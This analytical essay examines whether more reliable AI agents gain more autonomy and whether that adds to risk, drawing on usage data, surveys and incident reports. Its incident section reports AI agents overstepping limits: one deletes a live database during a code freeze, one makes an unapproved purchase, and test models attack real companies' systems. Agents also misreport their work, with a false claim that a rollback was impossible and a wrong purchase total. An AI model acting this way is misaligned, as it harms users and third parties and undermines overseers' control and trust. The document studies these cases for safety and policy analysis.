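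The interviewed teams mostly made their agents dependable through the scaffold. Fourteen of the 20 used off-the-shelf models with no further training, partly because a new version of the underlying model would make the training obsolete. Some were already using the deferral arrangement from the earlier examples. They had a second model rate its confidence in each answer, sent the low-confidence cases to experts and spot-checked the rest.

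### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, rather than survey answers. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

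The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it next stops. Experienced users seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

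A more reliable agent would need fewer corrections, but it would still lack facts that its user forgot to mention. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, describes both problems in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It says that models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints, and that people have to step in.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers from this that capability alone doesn't determine autonomy, and that users were learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports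 that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case.

If the overhang is real, it is a serious problem for premise 2, because habit and trust would still be limiting the use of agents after reliability had stopped doing so. But we would also expect a smooth curve if reliability mattered and users took weeks to notice that a new model made fewer mistakes. Comparing newcomers with veterans could also mislead, because people may have quit long before their 750th session if the agent kept failing them, leaving the users whose work suited it best.

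As evidence of the overhang, Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, compared with about 42 minutes for the longest turns. The company warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures human working time and the second measures how long the agent runs. Few people would also leave an agent alone with work that it fails half the time. Under the half-life model, a five-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about 46 minutes at 90%. Much of the apparent overhang may therefore be work that models can sometimes do, but not reliably enough for users to count on.

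Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. One would expect the reverse if people removed checks only where they trusted the agent most. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work. If the first explanation is right, people give agents some autonomy because checking is tedious, whether or not the agents are reliable.

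### Unaided research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish, without help, the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

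These are large gains in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. There is a hint of selection in the figures. Under the half-life model, a success rate of 46% would fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate on the longer tasks was 35%. The gap may arise partly because failure rates fall during a task, for which there is some evidence in the time-horizon data, but researchers presumably also give agents the long tasks that suit them.

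The type of task mattered more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of work monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of work writing code to run and serve models. An average across all tasks would therefore be a poor guide to where an agent can work alone. A manager who knows the success rate for each type of task can let the agent monitor training runs and keep engineers on the serving code, without a confidence score from the model.

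An unaided success rate doesn't show how much autonomy the agent had. When a task needed no intervention, a researcher may have read every line of the agent's work or approved the result unread. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes other limits in the figures OpenAI published in September. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

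OpenAI's researchers have nevertheless used agents more and more. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson at the research group Epoch AI, estimates the growth by valuing the agents' work at OpenAI's list prices. For the median researcher, that value was $2,400 a day in October, although some of the increase may come from more expensive models. When asked to imagine losing the agents, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. Researchers value the agents this highly even though the agents fail to finish, or need help with, more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

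### What 80,000 users worry about

Unreliability was the most common worry in the largest survey of users, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Huang, Carter et al., 2026). At first, this looks like strong support for premise 2. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude.ai users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025, and another Claude-based program sorted their answers into categories.

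| Worry | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Lack of rules and accountability | 14.7% |
| Excessive restrictions on AI | 11.7% |
| Existential risk | 6.7% |

The wording of the question limits what these figures can show. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the respondent's vision or values, which invites people to describe a future they would dislike. Someone who dreads an unreliable AI doctor might still use AI for everything today. People could also name several worries. They named 2.3 on average, and unreliability often came up alongside others. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

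In a separate analysis, the researchers found that 37% of interviews included a substantial mention of unreliability getting in the way of good decisions. Most of these respondents had experienced the problem themselves, while most of those who worried about losing work to AI were anticipating it. This makes the complaints about unreliability more credible than forecasts would be.

But errors didn't stop these respondents from using AI. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. The respondents were all active users who had found AI valuable enough to keep using, so the survey can't measure how many people unreliability drove away. The interviewer also didn't ask companies when they would let an agent act alone. The survey does show one way unreliability reduces an agent's value. About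 18% of respondents described productivity gains that proved illusory, nearly all from their own experience, for instance because checking the output took so long.

### Why people use agents that often fail

A simple calculation shows how an agent can fail often and still be worth using. Suppose a person needs w hours to do a task alone, and v hours to explain it to an agent and check the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes the failures from scratch. Delegating then takes v + (1 − p)w hours on average, which saves time whenever

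$$v < p\,w$$

For a task that takes a person three hours, OpenAI's success rates would give these limits:

| Success rate | Where OpenAI reported it | Most time that explaining and checking can take |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 41 minutes |
| 25% | Code for running and serving models | 45 minutes |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 2 hours 22 minutes |

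Programmers can often check code quickly by running tests, so even a 25% success rate may be enough to make delegation worthwhile. A half-finished attempt can also be useful, which makes delegation more attractive than the formula implies. In a field where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time barely helps. This difference in checking time may be one reason software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field for more than a few per cent.

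The spread of coding assistants shows that companies will use unreliable agents. But people have been checking these agents' work, so their spread doesn't refute premise 2. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves a researcher hours, but the researcher would be foolish to stop checking it. To save the checking time too, the agent would have to be reliable enough that its owner could tolerate the errors nobody catches.

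An agent's reliability also depends on its user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from novices and about twelve per instruction from experts. The difference persisted when the researchers compared sessions with similar work, task value and type of model. Novices reached what the study calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

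Those rates look low because the measure requires hard evidence, such as passing tests. By a looser standard, 77% of novice sessions and more than 90% of the others succeeded at least partly. Either way, knowledgeable users got more autonomous work out of Claude. Training staff to write better instructions might therefore extend an agent's autonomy, much as training the model does.

Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and left about 80% of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Better reliability would presumably make them more willing to delegate decisions about how to do the work. It is less clear that they would delegate more decisions about what to do, since an agent can't know what its user wants built until the user has decided.

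### Cost, integration, security and liability

Companies have reasons besides unreliability to hold agents back, and evidence for one barrier doesn't rule out the others. An agent may have to clear all of them before it can work alone. For example, a bank's agent that has no access to the ledger still can't make payments, even if it hallucinates less.

**Cost** seems to matter least. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that running an agent costs very little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saves. A few used cheaper open models because of high volume or rules about sensitive data. But these companies had already found a profitable use for agents, and cost may well have stopped others.

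Difficulty integrating agents with existing software is a more convincing alternative to unreliability as the obstacle to deployment. It limited what agents could do in some of the interviewed companies, and reducing hallucination would not have solved it. Capability gains can even make it worse, because prompts and scaffolds come to depend on how a particular model behaves. One team had to keep an old model running because a newer one broke its agent.

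Security overlaps with reliability. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a fault in a company's systems but an engineer had to repair it. Of the surveyed systems for which data handling was reported, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Training a model to resist planted instructions would reduce the danger from attackers, but the rest of the danger comes from permissions. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

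**Liability** is hard to separate from unreliability because it multiplies the cost of each error. In the earlier deferral example, an error cost 200, and the agent should have acted alone only when it was more than 96.2% likely to be right. If an error costs L and the other values stay the same, the threshold is

$$c = \frac{L+2}{L+10}$$

If an error cost 20 instead of 200, the threshold would fall to 73.3%, and an agent that was right 90% of the time could do every task unsupervised. Insurance, a limit on damages or a way to reverse a wrong payment could therefore have the same effect as a much more reliable agent. The company holds the agent back because of liability and unreliability together, and reducing either one enough would change its decision.

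Some companies may want a person in charge whatever the agent's error rate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. Pan and colleagues likewise think human oversight could last as a design principle. In Anthropic's survey, 21.9% of respondents worried about human autonomy, for example that AI would make decisions without oversight or that people would become passive. Greater reliability might not reassure them, since people tend to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

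### Does greater reliability lead to more autonomy?

All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would measure a gain in reliability and then check whether people gave the agent more freedom. Some figures for Anthropic's staff come close to this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

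Anthropic presents this as users granting more autonomy and getting better results. That may be right, but people intervene partly to correct mistakes, so interventions could have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes, even if users watched it as closely as before. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, with Claude judging which succeeded, while interventions are averaged over all sessions. Over the same months, Anthropic's models and product were improving and its staff were gaining experience. The figures are consistent with premise 2, but they don't separate the effect of reliability from these other changes.

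An experiment could separate them. Consider a vendor whose refund or insurance agents work for a few hundred teams, each with a manager who decides which cases a person must check. The vendor would assign the teams to four groups at random:

- One keeps its present agent and serves as the comparison.
- One gets an agent with the same average success rate but much better confidence scores. The training experiments with a Brier penalty suggest that this is feasible.
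- One keeps the present agent but gets a thorough test report on which kinds of case it handles dependably.
- One keeps the present agent, and the vendor agrees to pay for most of the damage from its errors.

After six months, the study would mainly measure the share of cases that no person checks, along with the number of errors in those cases. It would have to hold average success constant, because otherwise autonomy might rise simply because the agent could do more of the work. The managers would also have to be free to change their checking rules, which regulation would prevent in some industries.

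The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If the share of unchecked cases has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across teams, about 28 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. Six months should also give managers time to learn whether they can trust the new scores, which would address the slow learning that makes Anthropic's smooth curve hard to interpret.

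If only the teams with better confidence scores relaxed their checks, that would strongly support premise 2 for work on confidence scores. If the test reports had the same effect, then not knowing how reliable an agent is would itself be a barrier, and evaluation research would enable deployment too. If teams relaxed their checks just as much once someone else paid for the errors, companies could still give agents the same autonomy if reliability research were restricted, but those agents would make more mistakes.

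## Incident reports: which harms would better reliability have prevented?

If agents kept making avoidable mistakes, the damage would depend on how much of the harm from AI agents comes from mistakes. Premise 1 rests on the assumption that a good deal of it does, and documented incidents allow a rough check.

The causes fall into three groups. In a failure of competence, the agent lacks the knowledge or skill to get something right. In a failure to follow instructions, it breaks a clear rule. In a failure of judgement or values, it has enough information to see that an action may do serious harm and goes ahead anyway. Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with three incidents from 2024 and 2025, which they present as reliability failures. That description fits those three fairly well, but the more serious incidents of 2026 less well.

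### Wrong advice in New York

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot meant to answer business owners' questions using more than 2,000 city web pages. It told reporters that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three are illegal, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the bot also recommended itself for professional business advice, although a notice on its page warned against that use. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and the city took it down in February 2026. It is unknown how many owners broke the law by following its advice.

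The bot's wrong answers are the clearest failure of competence among the cases. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different wrong answers, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues' team. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Because the bot's answers varied, this remedy would probably have stopped some of the bad advice. Greater consistency alone would not have helped, since the bot could have given all ten the same wrong answer.

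Abstaining more often would not have been enough either, because the bot also declined questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes one set of 48 such questions, of which the bot left 23 unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. The auditors got nothing useful when they asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but got a detailed reply when they changed the wording to "5 year old kid". The bot needed better discrimination between sound and unsound answers, and more robustness to wording.

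### Two agents that acted without permission

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and, SFist (2025) reports, told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

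The deletion looks like a failure to follow instructions, and the false claim about the rollback looks like a hallucination, but the evidence on the cause is thin. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model can produce a plausible but false account of an error. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV. If its training had rewarded it for appearing to succeed, the case would belong partly under values.

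An agent that obeyed the freeze would not have deleted the database, and one that admitted it was unsure about the rollback would have spared Lemkin some alarm. But Replit's main remedy, which did not involve the model, was to begin separating development databases from live ones so that an agent working on a development database could not delete a live one. The Stack, a technology news site, dismissed the affair as a social media storm because backups existed and Lemkin had simply believed the agent.

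OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a much cheaper mistake. Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs nearby, according to his Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). It bought a dozen and had them delivered, for a total of $31.43. The eggs alone cost $13.19, more than twice the price on another site, and Operator misreported the total as $19.68, according to the version of the column in the NZ Herald. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action. The company acknowledged the failure, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases.

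Operator went beyond its user's request and broke its developer's rule about confirmation. It may have misread the request, which would make the first fault a failure of competence, but it should have followed the rule either way. More dependable instruction following would have prevented the purchase, and so would a payment page that did nothing until Fowler clicked on it.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

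The incidents of 2026 are harder to sort. Anthropic was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In each exercise, a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted an account. After its practice target shut down, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then withdrew once it recognised the company as real. An early version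 of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It then entered an outsider's system and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. That would make the incidents mainly failures of competence. In September Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now judged their behaviour misaligned because they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were reckless, meaning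 willing to risk harm to finish the task.

The new diagnosis is best supported for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of it as likely output from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system but mostly failed to do so while pursuing its task.

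Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. This is unusually direct evidence, and it suggests that calibration would have changed very little. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing. In the earlier deferral example, an agent had to be more than 96.2% sure before acting alone, even though the penalty for an error was only 20 times the reward for a correct task. Mythos 5's estimate of 5% left it only 95% sure that the target wasn't real, so it should have stopped.

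Better instruction following might have helped more. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. If the model took three more turns after the reminder, the figure fell to 40%. Training models to keep following instructions over more turns would address this, and might also help with cases like the Replit deletion. But the original exercise gave Mythos 5 no such instruction, so someone would still have had to write one.

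Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but always conceded that its actions were not permitted when asked who had authorised it. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model would probably have held back if it had judged its own authority more accurately. Its failure to ask the obvious question of who had authorised the attack could count as poor competence or poor judgement.

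The other two incidents began after the models' tasks had become impossible. When Anthropic offered the research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working exit, which is the simplest form of deferral, would probably have prevented both incidents. Robustness, under some definitions, could have made them worse. Rabanser and colleagues say a robust agent handles tool errors through retries or fallbacks "rather than abandoning the task", but abandoning the task was the right response in both cases.

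Anthropic had already built training tasks to teach this. Some contained a legitimate obstacle that made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The company left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Its staff also found the version without them, which had also been trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions, much more usable. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, a version trained with a broader set of alignment tasks averaged 2.8, and the released model averaged 4.1.

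The tasks resemble the rewards for saying "I don't know" in the hallucination experiments. Training a model to stop when it can't succeed seems to reduce failures of judgement as well as ordinary errors, which supports premise 1. But the decision to drop the tasks shows that a developer can make an agent both more convenient and less safe.

### Dependable service to a harmful user

Some harm occurs because an agent does what its user wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and other purposes, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In an earlier case, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025.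 Anthropic described it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI (Smith, 2025).

From the spies' point of view, the agent's obedience was correct behaviour. Fewer hallucinations would have helped them, because an invented password wastes an attacker's time. With better calibration, they would have known which of the agent's findings to check. Dependable obedience to the developer's ban on such attacks, even when a user asks for one, is the only kind of reliability that would clearly have protected the victims. Training a model to rank instructions by source is meant to produce this obedience, but it works only if the model recognises the request as an attack. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some reliability work, depending partly on whose instructions the agent learns to follow.

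### How the cases compare

| Case | Main failure | Most useful change in the model | Most useful change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York chatbot | Competence | Recognising which answers are unsound | Thorough testing before launch |
| Replit | Following instructions | Keeping to the freeze | A separate live database |
| Operator | Following instructions | Asking before paying | A payment page that requires a click |
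| Mythos 5 | Judgement | Acting on its doubts | No internet connection |
| Opus 4.7 | Judgement or competence | Checking its permission | A list of permitted targets |
| Research model and early Opus 4.6 | Judgement, after the task became impossible | Stopping sooner | A working way to quit |
| Espionage | None from the user's point of view | Refusing dependably | Monitoring of accounts |

The last column weakens the case for giving reliability research full credit for the harm it might have prevented. Simple engineering could have prevented most of these incidents, often sooner than better training could have. But engineers also make mistakes, as the open internet connection shows, and a model that behaves well gives some protection when they do.

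Sorting the incidents another way would change the totals, and the choice of categories can largely determine how many count as reliability failures. The Princeton team wants organisations to record which dimension of reliability failed in each incident. That would work for the New York chatbot, but the team's framework deliberately leaves out value alignment, so recklessness doesn't fit naturally into it. METR (2026) instead rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and what it did to hide this. Mythos 5 would rate high on the first measure and low on the second, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

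### Rates and harms avoided

Case reports can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Anthropic's July review found attacks on real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A wider search brought the total to seven in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, but the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't give the rate in ordinary use either.

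New York's figures show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the replies, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the city divided the negative ratings by all the questions and reported about 2%. The auditors rightly objected that users who left no rating may not have been satisfied, but users who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed. The city also claimed over 95% accuracy, while the New York City Comptroller calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August by counting every question asked.

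A single case can also mislead about how an agent tends to behave. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

Collections of incidents probably overstate the share of harm that comes from mistakes. Lemkin and Fowler noticed what their agents had done and had large audiences to tell. A fraudster whose agent works perfectly has no reason to report it, and the victim may not know that an agent was involved. Even in Anthropic's tests, the first two affected organisations the company reached had not noticed the intrusions.

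People are even less likely to report harms that an agent avoided, for example by asking before it bought eggs. Case reports also can't show how people would respond to a more reliable agent. If Operator made a tenth as many unwanted purchases per task but people gave it 20 times as many tasks, the number of unwanted purchases would double. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. To estimate how much harm reliability prevents, companies would also need to record how many tasks their agents attempted and how often an agent stopped or asked first.

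## Arguments over whether dependable agents raise or lower risk

The incidents reported so far did limited damage. Treaty drafters worry more about harms that have not happened, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control, and incident counts can't show whether dependable agents would make those harms more likely. The drafters have to rely on arguments about whether reliability unlocks economically valuable autonomy (premise 3) and whether this autonomy adds to the dangers that a restriction on AI research is meant to prevent (premise 4). Measurements help to assess parts of both premises.

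### Why both sides can accept premise 3

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, counts reliability as part of safety. More than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers from 11 countries took part in the meeting that produced it. The statement covers only work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and one of its three main parts is about building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems. The participants argued that such systems give people the confidence to adopt AI.

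They also looked for safety work that competitors could share without giving either side much of an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. Their examples were certain verification mechanisms, risk management standards, and risk evaluations. A method that makes one company's agents more dependable fits this category less easily, since customers would pay for it.

When the exchange reconvened in May 2026, participants said that worries about reliability and security were among the main obstacles to adopting agents. They welcomed progress on both because they expected it to enable innovation as well as protect people. This comes close to accepting premises 1 to 3, but the participants don't draw the conclusion because they regard adoption as a benefit.

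Some critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, see the same link between reliability and adoption but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that much of what is called safety research is capability research, because it gives companies the controllable products they want to sell. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much work on aligning AI speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Nielsen sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. On that view even a perfectly obedient agent is dangerous, so the dispute is mostly about premise 4.

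### How long unreliability will hold agents back

Premise 3 matters less if the barrier will soon disappear anyway, or if research can't do much to remove it. Both possibilities came up in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who later co-wrote the agent reliability study. Narayanan argued that agents must learn to handle rare problems inside real organisations, where errors cost money and people don't like being test subjects. He thought this explained why tools that write research reports were already more useful than shopping agents, which can buy the wrong thing.

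Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, suspected that agents lacked only one or two abilities, mainly noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. She thought that once AI matched people at these, developers might not need to collect large amounts of data for each job. Narayanan agreed that the gap between capability and reliability could in principle close quickly, but he did not expect it to.

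The disagreement between Narayanan and Cotra matters for any research restriction. If Narayanan is right, much of the improvement will come from using agents at work, which a limit on laboratory research would not cover. If Cotra is right, a single advance could make agents dependable in many jobs at once, and that advance would be a capability gain by almost any definition.

Cotra asked Narayanan whether a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights out of the box, in 2025 or 2026, would change his mind. He said it would be a big shift, and they agreed to use this as a test. It is debatable whether any product has passed. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its offshoots spread extremely fast in early 2026, which shows that many people want such an assistant but not that it does these tasks reliably.

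Measurements since the debate mostly support Narayanan's position. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) cites a test on real tax work in which the best models were right 78% of the time on one attempt, but right on all of five consecutive attempts 29% of the time. If both figures describe the same model, its errors were spread almost evenly over the tasks, because 0.78⁵ is 0.29. In that case, an accountant couldn't solve the problem by giving the agent only the returns it always gets right, because there would be hardly any.

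Even people who expect very rapid progress allow that reliable agents could take years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out views shared by Narayanan, his co-author Sayash Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within years. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

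Other evidence fits Cotra's account better. The training experiments showed that reinforcement learning has made agents better at repairing their own mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to how unevenly AI's abilities develop, and so underestimated how fast it could improve at tasks such as hacking. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the gradual view, but only until a discontinuity such as self-improving AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that adoption will be slow and that progress faces strict speed limits.

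VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reports, from Stanford's annual AI Index, that 88% of enterprises use AI even though agents still fail about a third of attempts on structured benchmarks. Premise 3 concerns unsupervised use, which the 88% figure doesn't measure separately.

### How dependable agents could add to the danger

The most indirect route is through **revenue**. A developer sells more dependable agents and spends the income on training a more capable model. This matters only if reliability brings in money the developer would not otherwise have, and if a lack of money is what limits its next training run. Participants in the 2026 Singapore exchange said revenue from frontier models had grown by over 400% in a year. Developers earned that money with agents that often fail, so their revenue can grow without dependable ones, though dependable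 ones might earn them more. A compute cap would also close off much of this route, because a developer at the legal limit couldn't spend the money on a larger run.

It could still spend the money on better algorithms, and **agents that do AI research** could help it find them. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026, but that doesn't show how much faster the research as a whole went. Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team agree that when AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose agents take over a share a of the work and do it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of at most

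$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating half the work at most doubles the pace. Automating 90% allows a tenfold increase, and 99% a hundredfold one. The last tasks that still need a person therefore matter most, and many of them may need a person only because agents can't do them dependably. This calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments take, which would probably limit the pace well before a hundredfold increase.

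Faster research would shorten the useful life of a compute cap. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI capabilities for safety, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, an illicit project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If dependable agents doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, both times would halve. Carlsmith adds that progress could slow during a pause because fewer people would work on capabilities and less computing power would go to experiments.

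Removing human checks could raise the risk even if ordinary errors became no more common. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 90% of an agent's mistakes, but the agent then improves so much that the company dismisses them. If the agent also does something severely harmful once in 100,000 tasks, for reasons unrelated to ordinary mistakes, the reviewers who might have caught it would be gone.

| | Before | After |
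|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes per 1,000 tasks | 100 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 0% |
| Ordinary mistakes that get through, per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Severe actions that get through, per million tasks | 1 | 10 |

The company sees no change in its error rate and saves the reviewers' wages, but severe actions get through ten times as often. The example assumes that reviewers would have recognised the severe actions, and that the training that reduced ordinary mistakes didn't make severe actions rarer. It also assumes that the company drops its checks completely, whereas experienced Claude Code users stopped approving every step but interrupted the agent more often.

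Checks may also be hard to restore once an organisation has rebuilt its work around AI. Skorburg thinks the most plausible lasting danger comes from handovers that people can't easily reverse, and borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover, and accumulative ones, in which many small disruptions gradually weaken society. Cotra and Narayanan discussed companies whose human chief executives must let AI decide everything because their competitors do. Narayanan agreed that companies would become this dependent, but he compared it to their dependence on the internet and doubted that it was a safety risk.

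Dependable agents would also enable more **misuse**, but how much more depends on how much a failure hurts the attacker. An agent that breaks into 5% of the systems it attacks has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one of 100. Greater consistency would save this attacker little more than some computing time. It would help far more with a fraud that must stay hidden for months, where one mistake can expose everything. Kapoor and Narayanan single out hacking as something AI agents can do on their own, and think it plausible but not certain that better agents will favour attackers over defenders. If so, unreliability gives the least protection against hacking, a kind of misuse that has already begun.

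### How dependable agents could make AI safer

The most obvious benefit is fewer accidents. According to Skorburg, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered over 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Total harm clearly falls when a safer car replaces a worse driver, but it may not fall when an agent creates new work instead of taking over a person's.

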